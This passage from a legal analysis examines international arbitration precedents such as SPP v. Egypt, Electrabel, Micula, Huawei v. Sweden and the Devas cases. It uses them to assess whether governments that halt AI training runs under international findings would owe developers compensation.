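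Egypt argued that the 1972 UNESCO convention on world heritage, which requires states to protect important cultural and natural sites, required it to cancel the project. SPP replied that Egypt had ratified the convention in February 1974, before it approved the resort, and had not mentioned it when it cancelled the project. Egypt had also waited until February 1979 to nominate the pyramids for the World Heritage List.

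In its May 1992 award in *Southern Pacific Properties (Middle East) Limited v. Arab Republic of Egypt*, the ICSID tribunal largely agreed with SPP. Under the convention, a state chooses which sites to nominate and an international committee decides whether to list them. Egypt therefore had no specific obligation to protect this land until the committee accepted its nomination in 1979. The convention did not by itself justify the 1978 cancellation, and it did not remove SPP's right to compensation.

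Any state may cancel a development on its territory to protect antiquities, so Egypt could act lawfully without relying on the convention. SPP accepted this and asked only for compensation. Egypt objected that it had not expropriated SPP, which had never owned the land, but the tribunal held that Egypt had taken the contractual rights SPP held through the joint venture. An AI developer that built a data centre with a state-owned company, on land provided by the state, could make a similar claim if the government cancelled the whole project.

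Egypt also argued that its approvals were invalid under Egyptian law, partly because some of the land had been protected since 1955. The tribunal replied that officials had given them with the apparent authority of the state and that SPP had relied on them. Like the American government in the eviction case, Egypt could not avoid payment by arguing that its officials had exceeded their powers. A government that had given a developer written approval for a training run would have the same difficulty.

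### How the heritage listing limited the damages

SPP's main claim was for $41 million, its share of the project's future profits. Its experts estimated sales up to 1995 and discounted them to their 1978 value. The tribunal rejected this method because the project was too new. The joint venture had sold only about 6 percent of its plots, so nearly all the expected sales were guesswork.

The tribunal had a second reason for denying lost profits. After the site joined the World Heritage List in 1979, selling more plots there would have been illegal under both international and Egyptian law, and a state does not have to compensate an investor for profits the investor could not lawfully have earned. Even with reliable figures, SPP could therefore have claimed lost profits only for the period before the listing.

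The tribunal still awarded SPP $5.1 million for its capital, loans and documented development costs, before interest and inflation. It added $3.1 million for the lost opportunity to make the project a success. It calculated this amount by subtracting SPP's capital and development spending from its 60 percent share of the sales before the cancellation. With legal costs, interest and an adjustment for inflation, the total came to $27.7 million. Mohamed Amin El Mahdi, the arbitrator appointed by Egypt, disagreed about the facts and the law in *A Dissenting Opinion*.

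Suppose a government halts a training run in January and a treaty body bans all runs of that size in June. On the reasoning of the tribunal in the Egyptian case, the developer could claim its wasted spending and perhaps its lost profits up to June, but not profits from later training, which would have been illegal. The ban would need legal force, because a report that only described the danger or recommended a halt would not make the later profits unlawful.

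This gives a government a reason to seek an international ruling after it has acted. Egypt nominated the pyramids for listing nine months after cancelling the resort, and SPP called Egypt's reliance on the convention an excuse invented afterwards. The tribunal accepted the listing because Egypt's decree of May 1978 and the antiquities authority's report showed that Egypt's concern for the site had been genuine from the start. A developer would have a stronger objection if the government had halted the training run for another reason and then asked an international body for a finding that would reduce the compensation it owed.

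The *Santa Elena* tribunal, by contrast, valued the land as a buyer would have in May 1978 and disregarded Costa Rica's later conservation policies, which the buyer could not have known about. UNESCO added the property to a World Heritage site in 2004, but under this approach even an earlier listing would have lowered the price only if buyers in 1978 had expected it.

The difference comes partly from what each tribunal was valuing. A tribunal that estimates profits year by year has to consider whether the business would still have been legal in each year, while a market price reflects only what buyers knew or feared on the day of the sale. A developer would therefore prefer a valuation on the day of the halt, especially if the international finding came as a surprise. If the body was investigating large training runs by then, a buyer would probably have paid less for the unfinished model,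 and the finding would affect the award under either method.

### The four cases compared

| Dispute | What the state did | Agreement it invoked | What the agreement required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010) | Ended sales of a pesticide | Aarhus Protocol | A reassessment, but not a ban | Canada paid nothing |
| *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000–2002) | Banned exports of PCB waste | Basel Convention | Controls on waste exports, but not this ban | Canada paid C$6.9 million |
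| *SPP v. Egypt* (1992) | Cancelled a resort | UNESCO heritage convention | No specific protection for the site until 1979 | Egypt ordered to pay US$27.7 million |
| *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000) | Expropriated land for a park | International duty to preserve the site | The tribunal did not examine this | Costa Rica ordered to pay US$16 million |

These results depended more on whether the state had taken property than on the agreements. Costa Rica expropriated land by decree, and Egypt took back land that it had committed to a joint venture. Both states had to pay, even though the tribunals considered their reasons legitimate. Canada restricted what two companies could sell or export but did not acquire their businesses, and neither company proved expropriation. One of them, S.D. Myers, recovered money only because Canada had discriminated against it.

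A halt that leaves the developer with its chips and model files would resemble the Canadian cases. If the government took the model files or the computing capacity, the developer could cite *Santa Elena* to argue that the international reason for the order did not affect the duty to pay compensation.

None of the tribunals found that the agreement had required the state to take the action it took when it did. The cases are therefore of little help in judging the position of a state that had no choice, for example because it was bound by an international body's decision. But a state can win without such an obligation, as Canada did against Chemtura. An agreement that only requires a review can be enough if the state carries out the review and acts on the result.

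The review mattered most where the state denied having taken anything. Canada's agency could show how it had assessed the danger of lindane, but Canada had no comparable assessment to explain why PCB waste could not go to Ohio. Egypt's antiquities authority had confirmed the remains before the cancellation, which helped Egypt show that it had acted lawfully. Egypt still had to pay, but SPP could claim only compensation for a lawful expropriation, not damages for an illegal act, which can be higher.

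A state with mixed motives did not automatically lose. In both Canadian cases, officials had commercial as well as environmental concerns. The agency that reviewed lindane knew about the trade problem with the United States, but it also had scientific findings about the risk to workers, and it treated all lindane sellers alike. The PCB ban favoured Canadian companies, and the government could not give a convincing environmental reason for it. A government that halted an AI developer could therefore probably admit that it also considered the effect on industry, as long as the safety case was strong enough on its own and the government treated local developers the same way.

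### What a developer would look for in the government's files

After a halt, a developer would want to know when officials decided to order it. If they drafted the order before the government's own review began, or before the international finding came out, that would suggest that the review or the finding was not the real reason. Chemtura could not prove that the agency had hidden its real reasons, because witnesses and documents supported the agency's account. Missing records from before the decision could also help the developer, as they helped persuade Born in the Philip Morris case.

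The developer would also look for contacts between the government and its competitors, such as letters asking for action or notes of meetings with ministers. Lobbying is normal and proves little by itself, but it becomes more damaging if the order closely follows a competitor's suggestion or arrives just as the developer is about to overtake local companies. Canada banned PCB exports within a month of the EPA's decision to let S.D. Myers import the waste. Exemptions for local laboratories would be just as important.

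An official's list of alternatives to a halt would also be useful. If safety staff had advised that tighter security or a smaller training run would deal with the danger, the developer could argue that the international agreement had left the government a choice and that the government had chosen the most damaging option. The list could help the government if it showed that staff had considered these alternatives and explained why they would not work. Legal advice on whether the agreement required a halt would be valuable too, but the government could usually keep it confidential.

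To support a claim of expropriation, the developer would search for any plan to use its chips, data centre or model. It would also want every written approval or promise, including those from officials who may have lacked the authority to give them. To support the amount of compensation it claimed, it would look for the government's correspondence with the international body. If the government had asked for the finding only after the halt, the developer could argue that the finding should not reduce its compensation for lost profits.

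Arbitrators can order a government to produce documents, and if it refuses without a good reason, they can assume the documents would have hurt its case. But governments often withhold cabinet papers and national security material, and an AI halt would probably involve both. The government can also ask for the developer's files, which may hurt the developer's claim, as the executive's meeting notes hurt Chemtura's.

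## Binding outside decisions: Bosphorus, Electrabel and Micula

Canada, Egypt and Costa Rica all relied on agreements that left them some choice. A state that carries out a binding order from an international body can argue that it had none. Ireland made this argument successfully after it impounded an aircraft, as did Hungary after it ended a power contract. Romania withdrew tax incentives so that it could join the EU, lost its case, and is still fighting over payment 13 years later.

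### The aircraft in Dublin

The applicant in the European Court of Human Rights case *Bosphorus Hava Yolları Turizm ve Ticaret Anonim Şirketi v. Ireland* (2005) was a Turkish charter company that had leased its only two aircraft, both Boeing 737s, from Yugoslavia's national airline for four years. In May 1993 Bosphorus flew one of them to Dublin for maintenance. A month earlier, as part of its sanctions over the war in Bosnia, the UN Security Council had ordered all states to impound aircraft in which a Yugoslav company held a majority or controlling interest. The European Community, the EU's forerunner, had put the order into a regulation that applied directly in its member states. Bosphorus paid the $250,000 maintenance bill, but Irish officials stopped the aircraft while it was waiting to take off.

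Nobody accused Bosphorus of evading the sanctions. Ireland was willing to send the aircraft back to Turkey, but the UN committee that supervised the sanctions refused. An Irish judge ruled for the company in 1994 because Yugoslavia's airline had no control over how Bosphorus ran its business. The government appealed, and in July 1996 the European Court of Justice held that the sanctions applied because the Yugoslav airline owned the aircraft. By then the lease had expired. The Security Council had suspended this part of the sanctions in 1994, which let the Yugoslav airline fly again, but the suspension did not cover aircraft that states had already impounded, so Bosphorus still could not use the one it had leased.

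Bosphorus took Ireland to the European Court of Human Rights, and all 17 judges ruled for Ireland. They treated the impounding as a control on the use of property, not a deprivation, although the company had lost about three years of a four-year lease. They found that Ireland had exercised no discretion, because the regulation required it to impound the aircraft and the Irish Supreme Court had to follow the European Court of Justice. Irish judges could not award compensation because the regulation implicitly ruled it out.

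Obeying an order did not by itself excuse Ireland, because otherwise states could escape the European Convention on Human Rights by transferring powers to an international organisation. The Strasbourg court presumes that a state has respected the Convention if it did only what the organisation required and the organisation's protection of fundamental rights is at least comparable to the Convention's. A claimant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection in its own case was "manifestly deficient". The Community met the standard because its courts could review its measures for compliance with fundamental rights. Six judges agreed with the result but worried that general approval of the Community's legal system would replace scrutiny of individual cases.

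A European government could rely on this presumption if it halted training because an EU decision required it to. A government that followed an order from a new AI treaty body probably could not, unless developers could challenge the body's findings before independent judges. Without the presumption, the Strasbourg court would decide for itself whether the halt struck a fair balance, although it would still give weight to the government's duty to comply. The presumption covers only what the organisation required. If the body ordered a six-month pause and the government imposed two years, the government would have to justify the other 18 months as its own policy.

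### The Hungarian power contract

In 1995 MVM, Hungary's state-owned electricity buyer, agreed to buy power from the Dunamenti power station until 2015. It guaranteed minimum purchases at prices that covered the station's costs and a return on investment. Electrabel, a Belgian company, became a shareholder in the station. Hungary joined the EU in 2004, and in June 2008 the European Commission decided that contracts of this kind gave the power stations unlawful state aid. The Commission told Hungary to stop the aid within six months, and the Hungarian parliament ended the contracts.

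Electrabel claimed compensation from Hungary under the Energy Charter Treaty. In ICSID's *Decision on Jurisdiction, Applicable Law and Liability* (2012), the tribunal held that Hungary was not responsible for what the Commission had ordered. It thought it would be "absurd" to hold Hungary liable for obeying an authority whose decisions the treaty recognised as binding. The EU was also a party to the treaty, and the tribunal left open whether an investor could hold the EU responsible for the Commission's decisions.

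An AI treaty body would probably not be a party to any investment treaty. A developer could therefore argue that the investment treaty it relies on does not recognise the body's authority, and that the developer would have nobody to sue if the host state were not responsible.

Electrabel's best argument was that the Commission had not expressly ordered Hungary to end the contracts. The Commission wrote only that the purchase obligations "contain" state aid, so perhaps Hungary could have amended them. The tribunal read the order together with its 84 pages of reasons, which referred to the contracts' termination, and concluded that no amendment could have removed the aid and left a contract worth having. Even if the order did not require termination, Hungary had not acted irrationally by reading it that way, and it did not have to challenge the Commission in court. A government that acted on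 a vaguely worded AI finding could use the same reasoning, but it would be safer if the finding specified which training runs had to stop.

The expropriation claim failed for a different reason. The tribunal measured Electrabel's loss against its whole interest in the power station, not the contract alone, and found the loss too small to amount to expropriation.

EU law allowed Hungary to compensate the stations for investments they could no longer recover, but did not require it to. Hungary estimated Dunamenti's unrecovered costs at 147.5 billion forints (about $777 million), subtracted the 125.4 billion forints of unlawful aid it was entitled to reclaim, and refused to pay the difference of about $117 million. The tribunal postponed this part of the claim because the final figure depended on the station's results up to 2015. It warned that refusing to pay a significantly larger sum would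 probably breach the treaty.

The tribunal dismissed the remaining claim in November 2015. According to IISD's *ICSID tribunal dismisses final claim for compensation* (2016), the tribunal found that Hungary had reasonably balanced the investors' interests against a strained national budget. Hungary had never promised Electrabel a particular return, and under the contract the power station bore the risk that the law would change. EDF, a French company with a similar investment, had won some compensation from another tribunal. The Electrabel arbitrators acknowledged that the two awards might seem inconsistent, but said that EDF had apparently argued its case differently.

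### The Romanian tax incentives

In 1998 Romania offered ten years of tax incentives to companies that invested in its poorer regions. Ioan and Viorel Micula, Romanian-born brothers who had become Swedish citizens, built food and drink factories in the north-west. UNCTAD's *Micula v. Romania (I)* puts their contributions at more than €200 million. Romania ended most of the incentives early, in 2005, because they conflicted with EU state aid rules. Romania joined the EU in January 2007.

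The brothers and their companies sued under a 2002 treaty between Sweden and Romania. According to HSF Kramer (2014), a law firm, they argued that Romania had committed itself for ten years through its legislation and their permits. In December 2013 a majority of the tribunal ruled for them. It accepted that joining the EU was a rational reason to withdraw the incentives, but held that Romania had defeated expectations it had created and had failed to warn the investors in time. Romania had also kept the brothers' obligations under the scheme in force after removing most of the benefits. Georges Abi-Saab, who dissented, thought Romania had been careless but had not lacked transparency.

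The tribunal awarded about €178 million, by the estimate in Linklaters' *CJEU disagrees with the UK Supreme Court in Micula saga*. The European Commission then forbade Romania to pay. In 2015 it decided that the compensation would itself be unlawful state aid, because it would replace the incentives Romania had withdrawn. It also ordered Romania to recover anything it had already paid.

The EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decision in 2019 because Romania had withdrawn the incentives before it joined the EU. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling in January 2022, reasoning that the brothers had acquired their right to the money through the 2013 award, when Romania was already a member. The General Court then sided with the Commission in 2024, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Yet Another Chapter in the Micula Saga* describes. Dumbraveanu (2026) reports in *O nouă lovitură pentru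 România în disputa cu frații Micula* that Athanasios Rantos, an advocate general at the Court of Justice, has recommended annulling the 2024 judgment. He considers the award compensation for a broken treaty obligation, not a subsidy. The judges do not have to follow his advice.

The brothers have also pursued Romania's assets abroad. The UK Supreme Court allowed them to enforce the award in February 2020 because the ICSID convention required it. The Court of Justice later held that the ruling breached EU law, which still applied in Britain during the transition after Brexit, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Last Gasps of Brexit*. In April 2026 a federal judge in Washington imposed a third sanction on Romania for failing to provide evidence in the enforcement case. Dumbraveanu puts the sanctions at $21 million in total and says the debt had passed $356 million by 2019.

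The Commission has continued to question such payments. In 2026 it opened investigations into whether Bulgaria could pay an award of more than €61 million and whether Romania could pay €42 million to a group of solar investors (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *The Next Battle Over Intra-EU Awards*; Micheletti, 2026, *EU probes Romanian payout in green energy arbitration case*). An EU government might also be forbidden to pay an award won by an AI developer.

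### Why Romania lost and the others won

Ireland and Hungary were already EU members when they received their orders. Romania was still negotiating membership, so EU law did not yet bind it, and it withdrew the incentives so that it could join. A developer could compare Romania to a government that halted training to join an AI treaty.

But Hungary had also chosen to join the EU, several years after signing the power contract, and Electrabel complained that Hungary had not protected the contract in its accession negotiations. The tribunal found that Hungary had not handled those negotiations unfairly. The developer's argument that the government brought the obligation on itself is therefore weak unless the government had also made a promise that conflicts with the obligation.

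In the majority's view, Romania had made such a promise. Its law offered incentives for a fixed period to persuade people to invest where they otherwise might not have. MVM's contract also had a fixed term but left the risk of legal change with the power station, and Ireland had promised Bosphorus nothing. A government would be in a position like Romania's if it granted a ten-year training licence and then joined a treaty that required it to withdraw the licence. It could protect itself by stating in the licence that future treaty obligations would take priority.

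The investor's home state matters mainly in investment arbitration. The Electrabel tribunal said that if the Energy Charter Treaty and EU law conflicted, EU law would prevail between Belgium and Hungary because both were EU members. An investor from outside the EU would keep its rights under the treaty. When Romania withdrew the Miculas' incentives, Sweden was an EU member but Romania was not, so the two countries did not yet share the same obligations. Bosphorus was a Turkish company, and Turkey was outside the Community, but that did not help it because a human-rights claim does not depend on nationality.

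By this reasoning, an AI treaty would protect least against claims by a developer whose home state had refused to join. Even between members the outcome is uncertain, because the Vattenfall tribunal later gave the Energy Charter Treaty priority over EU law.

### When the Security Council decides

A Security Council decision would avoid most of these difficulties. Article 25 of the UN Charter requires member states to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives their Charter obligations priority over those under any other international agreement, whichever came first. If the Council ordered every state to stop training runs above a certain size, a government could invoke Article 103 against developers from almost anywhere, because nearly every country belongs to the UN.

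The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, applied the rule in 1992 after Libya refused to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that an aviation treaty allowed it to try them itself. The ICJ declined to protect Libya's rights under that treaty while the case continued, because a Security Council resolution appeared to override them.

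Other bodies that might deal with AI do not clearly have this advantage. A decision under an AI treaty would create an obligation under that treaty, not under the UN Charter, even if UN officials ran the body that made it. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, as are some Security Council resolutions. A binding Council decision would be hard to obtain, because the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, can each veto it.

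A binding Security Council decision to halt training might not settle whether a government owes the developer compensation. Article 103 of the UN Charter applies only where two obligations conflict, and a government can usually both halt a training run and compensate the developer. The Council would have to rule out compensation to create a clear conflict. It did something similar in its 1992 sanctions on Yugoslavia, when it told states to prevent Yugoslav parties from claiming over contracts that the sanctions had disrupted.

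The Strasbourg court also expects some judicial review of what states do under UN orders. In *Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016), the Security Council had listed a former Iraqi official, which required states to freeze his assets and hand them over. The Strasbourg court held that Switzerland had violated his right to a fair hearing because Swiss courts refused to check whether his listing was arbitrary. A developer that the Council named individually could ask for at least the same check.

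### The defence of necessity

A government that is not under a binding order can plead necessity. This defence is usually defined by Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but tribunals generally accept Article 25 as customary law. The state has to satisfy every element of the defence.

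| Element | How an international finding could help |
|---|---|
| The state was protecting an essential interest | Little, because public safety clearly qualifies |
| The interest faced a grave and imminent peril | It could be the main evidence of how serious and how close the danger was |
| The act was the only way to protect the interest | Only if the body had examined the alternatives and explained why they would fail |
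| The act did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community | It could show that other countries faced the same danger |
| The treaty does not exclude the defence | Not at all, because this depends on the treaty's terms |
| The state did not contribute to the situation | Little, and it could hurt a government that the body had criticised for lax supervision |

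The peril does not have to be immediate. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on dams it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia on the Danube, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the ICJ said that a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found that Hungary had not proved this and could have dealt with the risks in other ways. That standard is hard to meet for AI, where a finding might put the chance of a catastrophe at a few percent. The International Law Commission's commentary is more helpful to governments because it accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

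Two tribunals reached opposite conclusions about Argentina's economic crisis. In the 1990s Argentina had let privatised gas companies calculate their prices in dollars and raise them in line with American inflation, but by January 2002 it had ended both rights. Two American investors, CMS and LG&E, sued under the same treaty. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal rejected Argentina's necessity defence. It thought the crisis was severe but not a total collapse, that Argentina had other options, and that Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to it. The tribunal awarded CMS $133.2 million.

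The tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006) instead excused Argentina from December 2001 to April 2003. It pointed to successive presidential resignations and unemployment of almost 25 percent, and found no proof that Argentina had contributed to the crisis. It relied mainly on the treaty's security clause and cited the customary defence in support. Argentina still had to pay LG&E $57.4 million for losses outside that period.

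The tribunals differed partly because they asked different questions about the "only way". The CMS tribunal looked for alternatives to what Argentina had done. The LG&E tribunal asked whether Argentina needed a broad economic recovery plan, and paid less attention to whether the plan had to include gas prices. After a halt, the developer would ask whether the government had to stop this particular run, while the government would argue that it needed emergency controls on AI in general. A finding about AI as a whole would support the government's argument without showing that it had to stop this run.

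Even a government that proved every element of necessity might have to pay compensation. Article 27 of the same articles leaves open whether the state owes compensation for losses caused while the necessity lasts. The CMS tribunal thought that Argentina would have owed it even if its necessity defence had succeeded, while the LG&E tribunal held that the investor had to bear the loss. The defence also lasts only as long as the peril, so once the developer had made the training safe, the government would have to lift the halt or find another defence.

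### Treaties and the US Constitution

An American developer could still rely on the Fifth Amendment if a treaty required the halt. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a US military trial was unconstitutional even though an agreement with Britain allowed it. The military court had convicted Clarice Covert, without a jury, of murdering her husband, an air force sergeant, at a base in England. Justice Black, writing for four justices, said that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits. The case concerned jury trials, but the principle also covers compensation for property.

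The Supreme Court left room for such a claim in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free American hostages in Tehran, President Carter had agreed to move American companies' lawsuits against Iran to an international tribunal. The Court upheld the arrangement but said a company could sue the United States for compensation if it believed the suspension of its claims was a taking. A halted developer could make the same kind of claim.

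A treaty body's later decisions have less legal force in American courts than the treaty itself. Members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had allowed the United States to keep using some of the pesticide methyl bromide on certain conditions. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency for permitting more than those conditions allowed. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that the members' decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. If they were, an international body could change American law without a vote in Congress, which the judges thought would raise serious constitutional problems.

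The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). It accepted that an ICJ judgment bound the United States internationally, but held that American courts did not have to apply it unless Congress made it domestic law. It also held that the president could not make the judgment domestic law without Congress.

A president who wanted to halt training because of an international finding would therefore need a statute authorising it. Congress provided one for Security Council sanctions in the United Nations Participation Act of 1945. But that law covers economic relations and communications with foreign countries and their nationals, so it would not clearly allow a president to stop an American company from training a model at home. If the president acted without authority, the developer could ask a federal court to lift the order and might also have a claim under *Darby*,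 the pandemic eviction case.

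## Technology investors excluded on security grounds

In October 2020 Sweden barred the Chinese equipment maker Huawei from its new 5G mobile networks, and Huawei is seeking compensation through arbitration. The case resembles an AI halt more closely than the disputes over tobacco or toxic waste do, because Sweden acted against an advanced technology out of fear of what it might make possible. No international body had ordered the ban. The tribunal has yet to publish a ruling, but two others have considered a security defence by India and reached different results.

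### Sweden's ban on Huawei

Sweden's telecoms regulator, PTS, let four operators take part in its 5G frequency auction on condition that they installed no equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in the central functions of the new networks. By January 1, 2025, they also had to remove both companies' equipment from any older infrastructure they reused for 5G. PTS relied on an assessment by the Security Police and the armed forces. Huawei says in its *Request for Arbitration* (2022) that it had no security incidents in 20 years in Sweden and that the authorities never specified the danger.

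A Stockholm court suspended the ban in November 2020, but an appeal court lifted the suspension five weeks later and the auction went ahead in January 2021. Huawei later lost in the Swedish courts. Winning might not have helped much by then, because the operators had already designed their networks without Huawei's equipment.

Sweden had some guidance from the EU, which agreed on a "toolbox" for 5G security in January 2020. The toolbox recommended restrictions on high-risk suppliers but left each government to decide which suppliers those were. Börje Ekholm, the head of Huawei's Swedish rival Ericsson, told the Financial Times that the toolbox was good but that the ban was the regulator's "own interpretation" of it. Huawei quotes him because his company stood to gain from the ban.

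In June 2023, the European Commission named Huawei and ZTE as riskier than other suppliers and called the national bans justified. In April 2024 it asked to intervene in Huawei's arbitration against Sweden, as ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024) records. Sweden supported the request and Huawei opposed it. The Commission's view supports Sweden's case, but it came more than two years after the ban, and Huawei can argue that the tribunal should consider only what the regulator knew in 2020. An AI developer could make the same objection to a finding published after its training was halted.

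### Huawei's claim

Huawei is suing under a 1982 treaty between China and Sweden. It alleges unfair treatment, discrimination in favour of Swedish companies, and expropriation. The treaty contains no express promise to treat Chinese investors as well as Swedish ones, but its *most-favoured-nation clause* entitles them to treatment as good as Sweden gives investors from other countries. Huawei relies on this clause to invoke such a promise in Sweden's treaty with Hong Kong.

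Huawei estimated its lost revenue for 2021 to 2025 at 5.2 billion kronor, or about €520 million, and said the full loss would be much larger because the licences last 25 years. The claim reportedly exceeds $625 million, according to Lightfoot and colleagues. The revenue figure overstates the loss for those years because Huawei saved the cost of making and installing the equipment.

ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023) sets out Sweden's main objections to Huawei's claim. Huawei owns its Swedish subsidiary through a Dutch company, and Sweden argues that the treaty protects only Chinese investors who invest directly. Sweden also says Huawei never had a right to supply the 5G networks, because its customers still needed licences that the state could refuse. Huawei replies that it had contracts for 5G equipment, and that its claim also covers the 3G and 4G equipment operators had to remove.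 The tribunal refused to hear these objections in a separate preliminary phase, but did not decide whether they were right.

The objection about 5G rights would also apply to an AI developer's claim over a model it had not yet trained. The loss of something already in use is easier to prove. In June 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026) reported that a Copenhagen court had awarded about $12 million to TDC NET, a Danish network operator that the state had forced to remove Huawei equipment. The court held that the forced removal went beyond regulation. TDC NET did not need a treaty because it could sue under Danish law. On similar facts, a cloud company ordered to remove working chips would have a better case than a developer told not to start a training run.

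The Huawei tribunal held its hearing in London from November 25 to December 5, 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set a June 2025 deadline for the last submissions. *AI Data Center Buildout*, a mid-2026 survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, still lists the case as pending.

The China–Sweden treaty has no security exception, so Sweden has to defend the ban as ordinary regulation or plead necessity. It can also ask the arbitrators to defer to its judgment on security. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* cites the 2020 award in *Global Telecom v. Canada*, where the tribunal deferred to Canada in this way. Canada had stopped an Egyptian company from converting its non-voting shares in a joint venture into voting shares.

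### India's cancelled satellite contract

In 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease capacity on two satellites to Devas, an Indian start-up that wanted to sell mobile broadband and video. The lease included a block of scarce radio spectrum. In February 2011 a cabinet committee on security decided to cancel the contract. The government said it needed the spectrum for the armed forces and paramilitary police, but also for railways, public utilities and other social purposes. The contract had also become a political embarrassment because critics said Antrix had sold the spectrum too cheaply.

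Foreign shareholders in Devas brought two arbitrations. Three Mauritian companies sued under India's treaty with Mauritius, and Deutsche Telekom, which owned about a fifth of Devas, sued under India's treaty with Germany. Both treaties had a security clause, but the Mauritius clause protected any action by a state "directed to the protection of its essential security interests", while the German clause protected restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for that purpose.

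In *CC/Devas v. India* (2016), a majority of the tribunal held that India had to prove only that the cancellation was directed at security, not that it was necessary. The majority accepted this for the spectrum meant for military use, which it put at 60 percent of the total with little explanation. It held that India had expropriated the other 40 percent and had to pay for it. David Haigh, who dissented, would have rejected the security defence entirely. In 2020 the tribunal awarded the Mauritian companies about $111 million plus interest.

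The tribunal in *Deutsche Telekom v. India* (2017) applied a stricter test because of the word "necessary" in the treaty. It asked whether the cancellation was mainly aimed at essential security and whether India needed it for that purpose. Railways and social uses did not qualify as essential security, and India had not shown that military needs required it to cancel the whole contract. The tribunal therefore rejected the defence completely and found that India had treated Deutsche Telekom unfairly. It awarded about $93 million plus interest, although Deutsche Telekom owned less of Devas than the Mauritian companies did together.

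The wording probably explains much of the difference, but the two tribunals also assessed the evidence differently. Haigh applied the looser clause and still found against India on security.

A government could easily have more than one reason for halting AI training. Suppose officials stopped a training run because the model was dangerous and because hospitals and factories needed the electricity. Under the Mauritius clause, a tribunal might reduce the developer's compensation by the share of the decision it attributed to security. Under the German clause, the government could lose the security defence entirely unless it showed that the danger alone required the halt.

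India has resisted paying the investors in Devas. In 2022 its Supreme Court upheld the company's liquidation for fraud, and the investors have pursued Indian assets abroad. However, an ICSID study of awards up to 2021, cited by Quinn Emanuel, found that states paid voluntarily or settled in about 90 percent of the damages cases with a known outcome.

### Clauses that let the state decide

Both Indian clauses left the final decision to the tribunal. Many newer treaties instead allow a state to take measures "that it considers necessary" for its essential security. Lawyers call such clauses *self-judging*. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that the United Kingdom joined in 2024, contains one. A tribunal can still ask whether the state invoked the clause in good faith. The International Court of Justice took this approach in *Djibouti v. France* (2008), which concerned a treaty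 that let France refuse legal assistance if it considered its security at risk.

The 2007 trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, known as KORUS, gives arbitrators even less discretion. Under a footnote, if a state invokes the security exception in an investment case, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". The United States could therefore defeat a Korean investor's claim over an AI halt by invoking the exception. South Korea has the same protection against American investors, including shareholders of the online retailer Coupang, who have threatened a KORUS claim over the Korean government's response to a data breach.

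Some treaties borrow their security clause from world trade law. The clause lets the state decide what is necessary, but only in listed situations, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a World Trade Organization panel held that it could check for itself whether such an emergency existed. A dangerous training run in a domestic data centre would not obviously qualify, unless it had caused a crisis with another country.

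### When an AI finding concerns security

Whether an international finding counts as a security matter would depend on its content, not its publisher. A finding that a model could help attackers shut down power grids, or could escape human control, would concern essential security on almost any reading of the term, while a finding about lost jobs or copyright would not. Political bias is a less clear case. White & Case suggests that a government might ban a biased foreign model as a threat to national security, but a tribunal that took the *Deutsche Telekom* approach would probably want evidence of something more serious than objectionable answers.

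How much the finding helped would then depend on the clause:

| Wording of the security clause | What the finding could do for the state |
|---|---|
| Action "directed to" security | Show that security was the real purpose of the halt |
| Restrictions "necessary" for security | Support the halt if it explained why milder measures would fail |
| Measures the state "considers necessary" | Show good faith, provided officials had relied on it |
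| The KORUS clause | Very little, because invoking the exception is enough |

KORUS and the CPTPP also protect measures a state considers necessary to fulfil its obligations on international peace and security. A binding Security Council decision to stop training would create such an obligation, but a scientific panel's report would not, so a government that acted on a report would have to rely on its own security interests.

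A state that succeeds with a security defence may still face a claim for compensation. The *CC/Devas* majority awarded nothing for the 60 percent of the spectrum it attributed to security. But in *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021), a majority held that an environmental exception allowed Colombia to ban mining in high-altitude wetlands but did not excuse it from paying compensation. Investors will probably make the same argument about security exceptions that do not mention compensation.

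### Which AI investors have a treaty

OpenAI and Anthropic could not bring a treaty claim against the United States, because it is their own state. Their foreign shareholders might be able to, since most treaties protect shares and Deutsche Telekom won its claim as a minority shareholder. But the US government has long argued that minority shareholders cannot recover for harm done to the company itself, and tribunals have disagreed about this.

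The result would depend heavily on the shareholder's home country. SK Telecom, a Korean company, and GIC, a Singaporean state fund, have both invested in Anthropic, and each could try to use its country's trade agreement with the United States. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank, a Japanese group that is one of its largest, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, and neither has such an agreement to use. Some of the foreign investors with the most to lose from an American halt therefore have no direct treaty claim.

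The table shows the main treaties that allow investors to sue, with the year of signature.

| State that orders the halt | Foreign investors with a treaty to try | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| United States | South Korea (KORUS, 2007), Singapore (trade agreement, 2003), Bahrain (1999), Oman (2006), and several eastern EU members, such as Poland and Romania | United Kingdom, Japan, Germany, France, UAE, Saudi Arabia |
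| United Kingdom | Japan and Singapore (CPTPP), South Korea (1976), UAE (1992) | United States, Germany, France |
| EU member states | Varies by member: for example, UAE against Germany (1997), South Korea against the Netherlands (2003) | Japan, and the United States against most western members |
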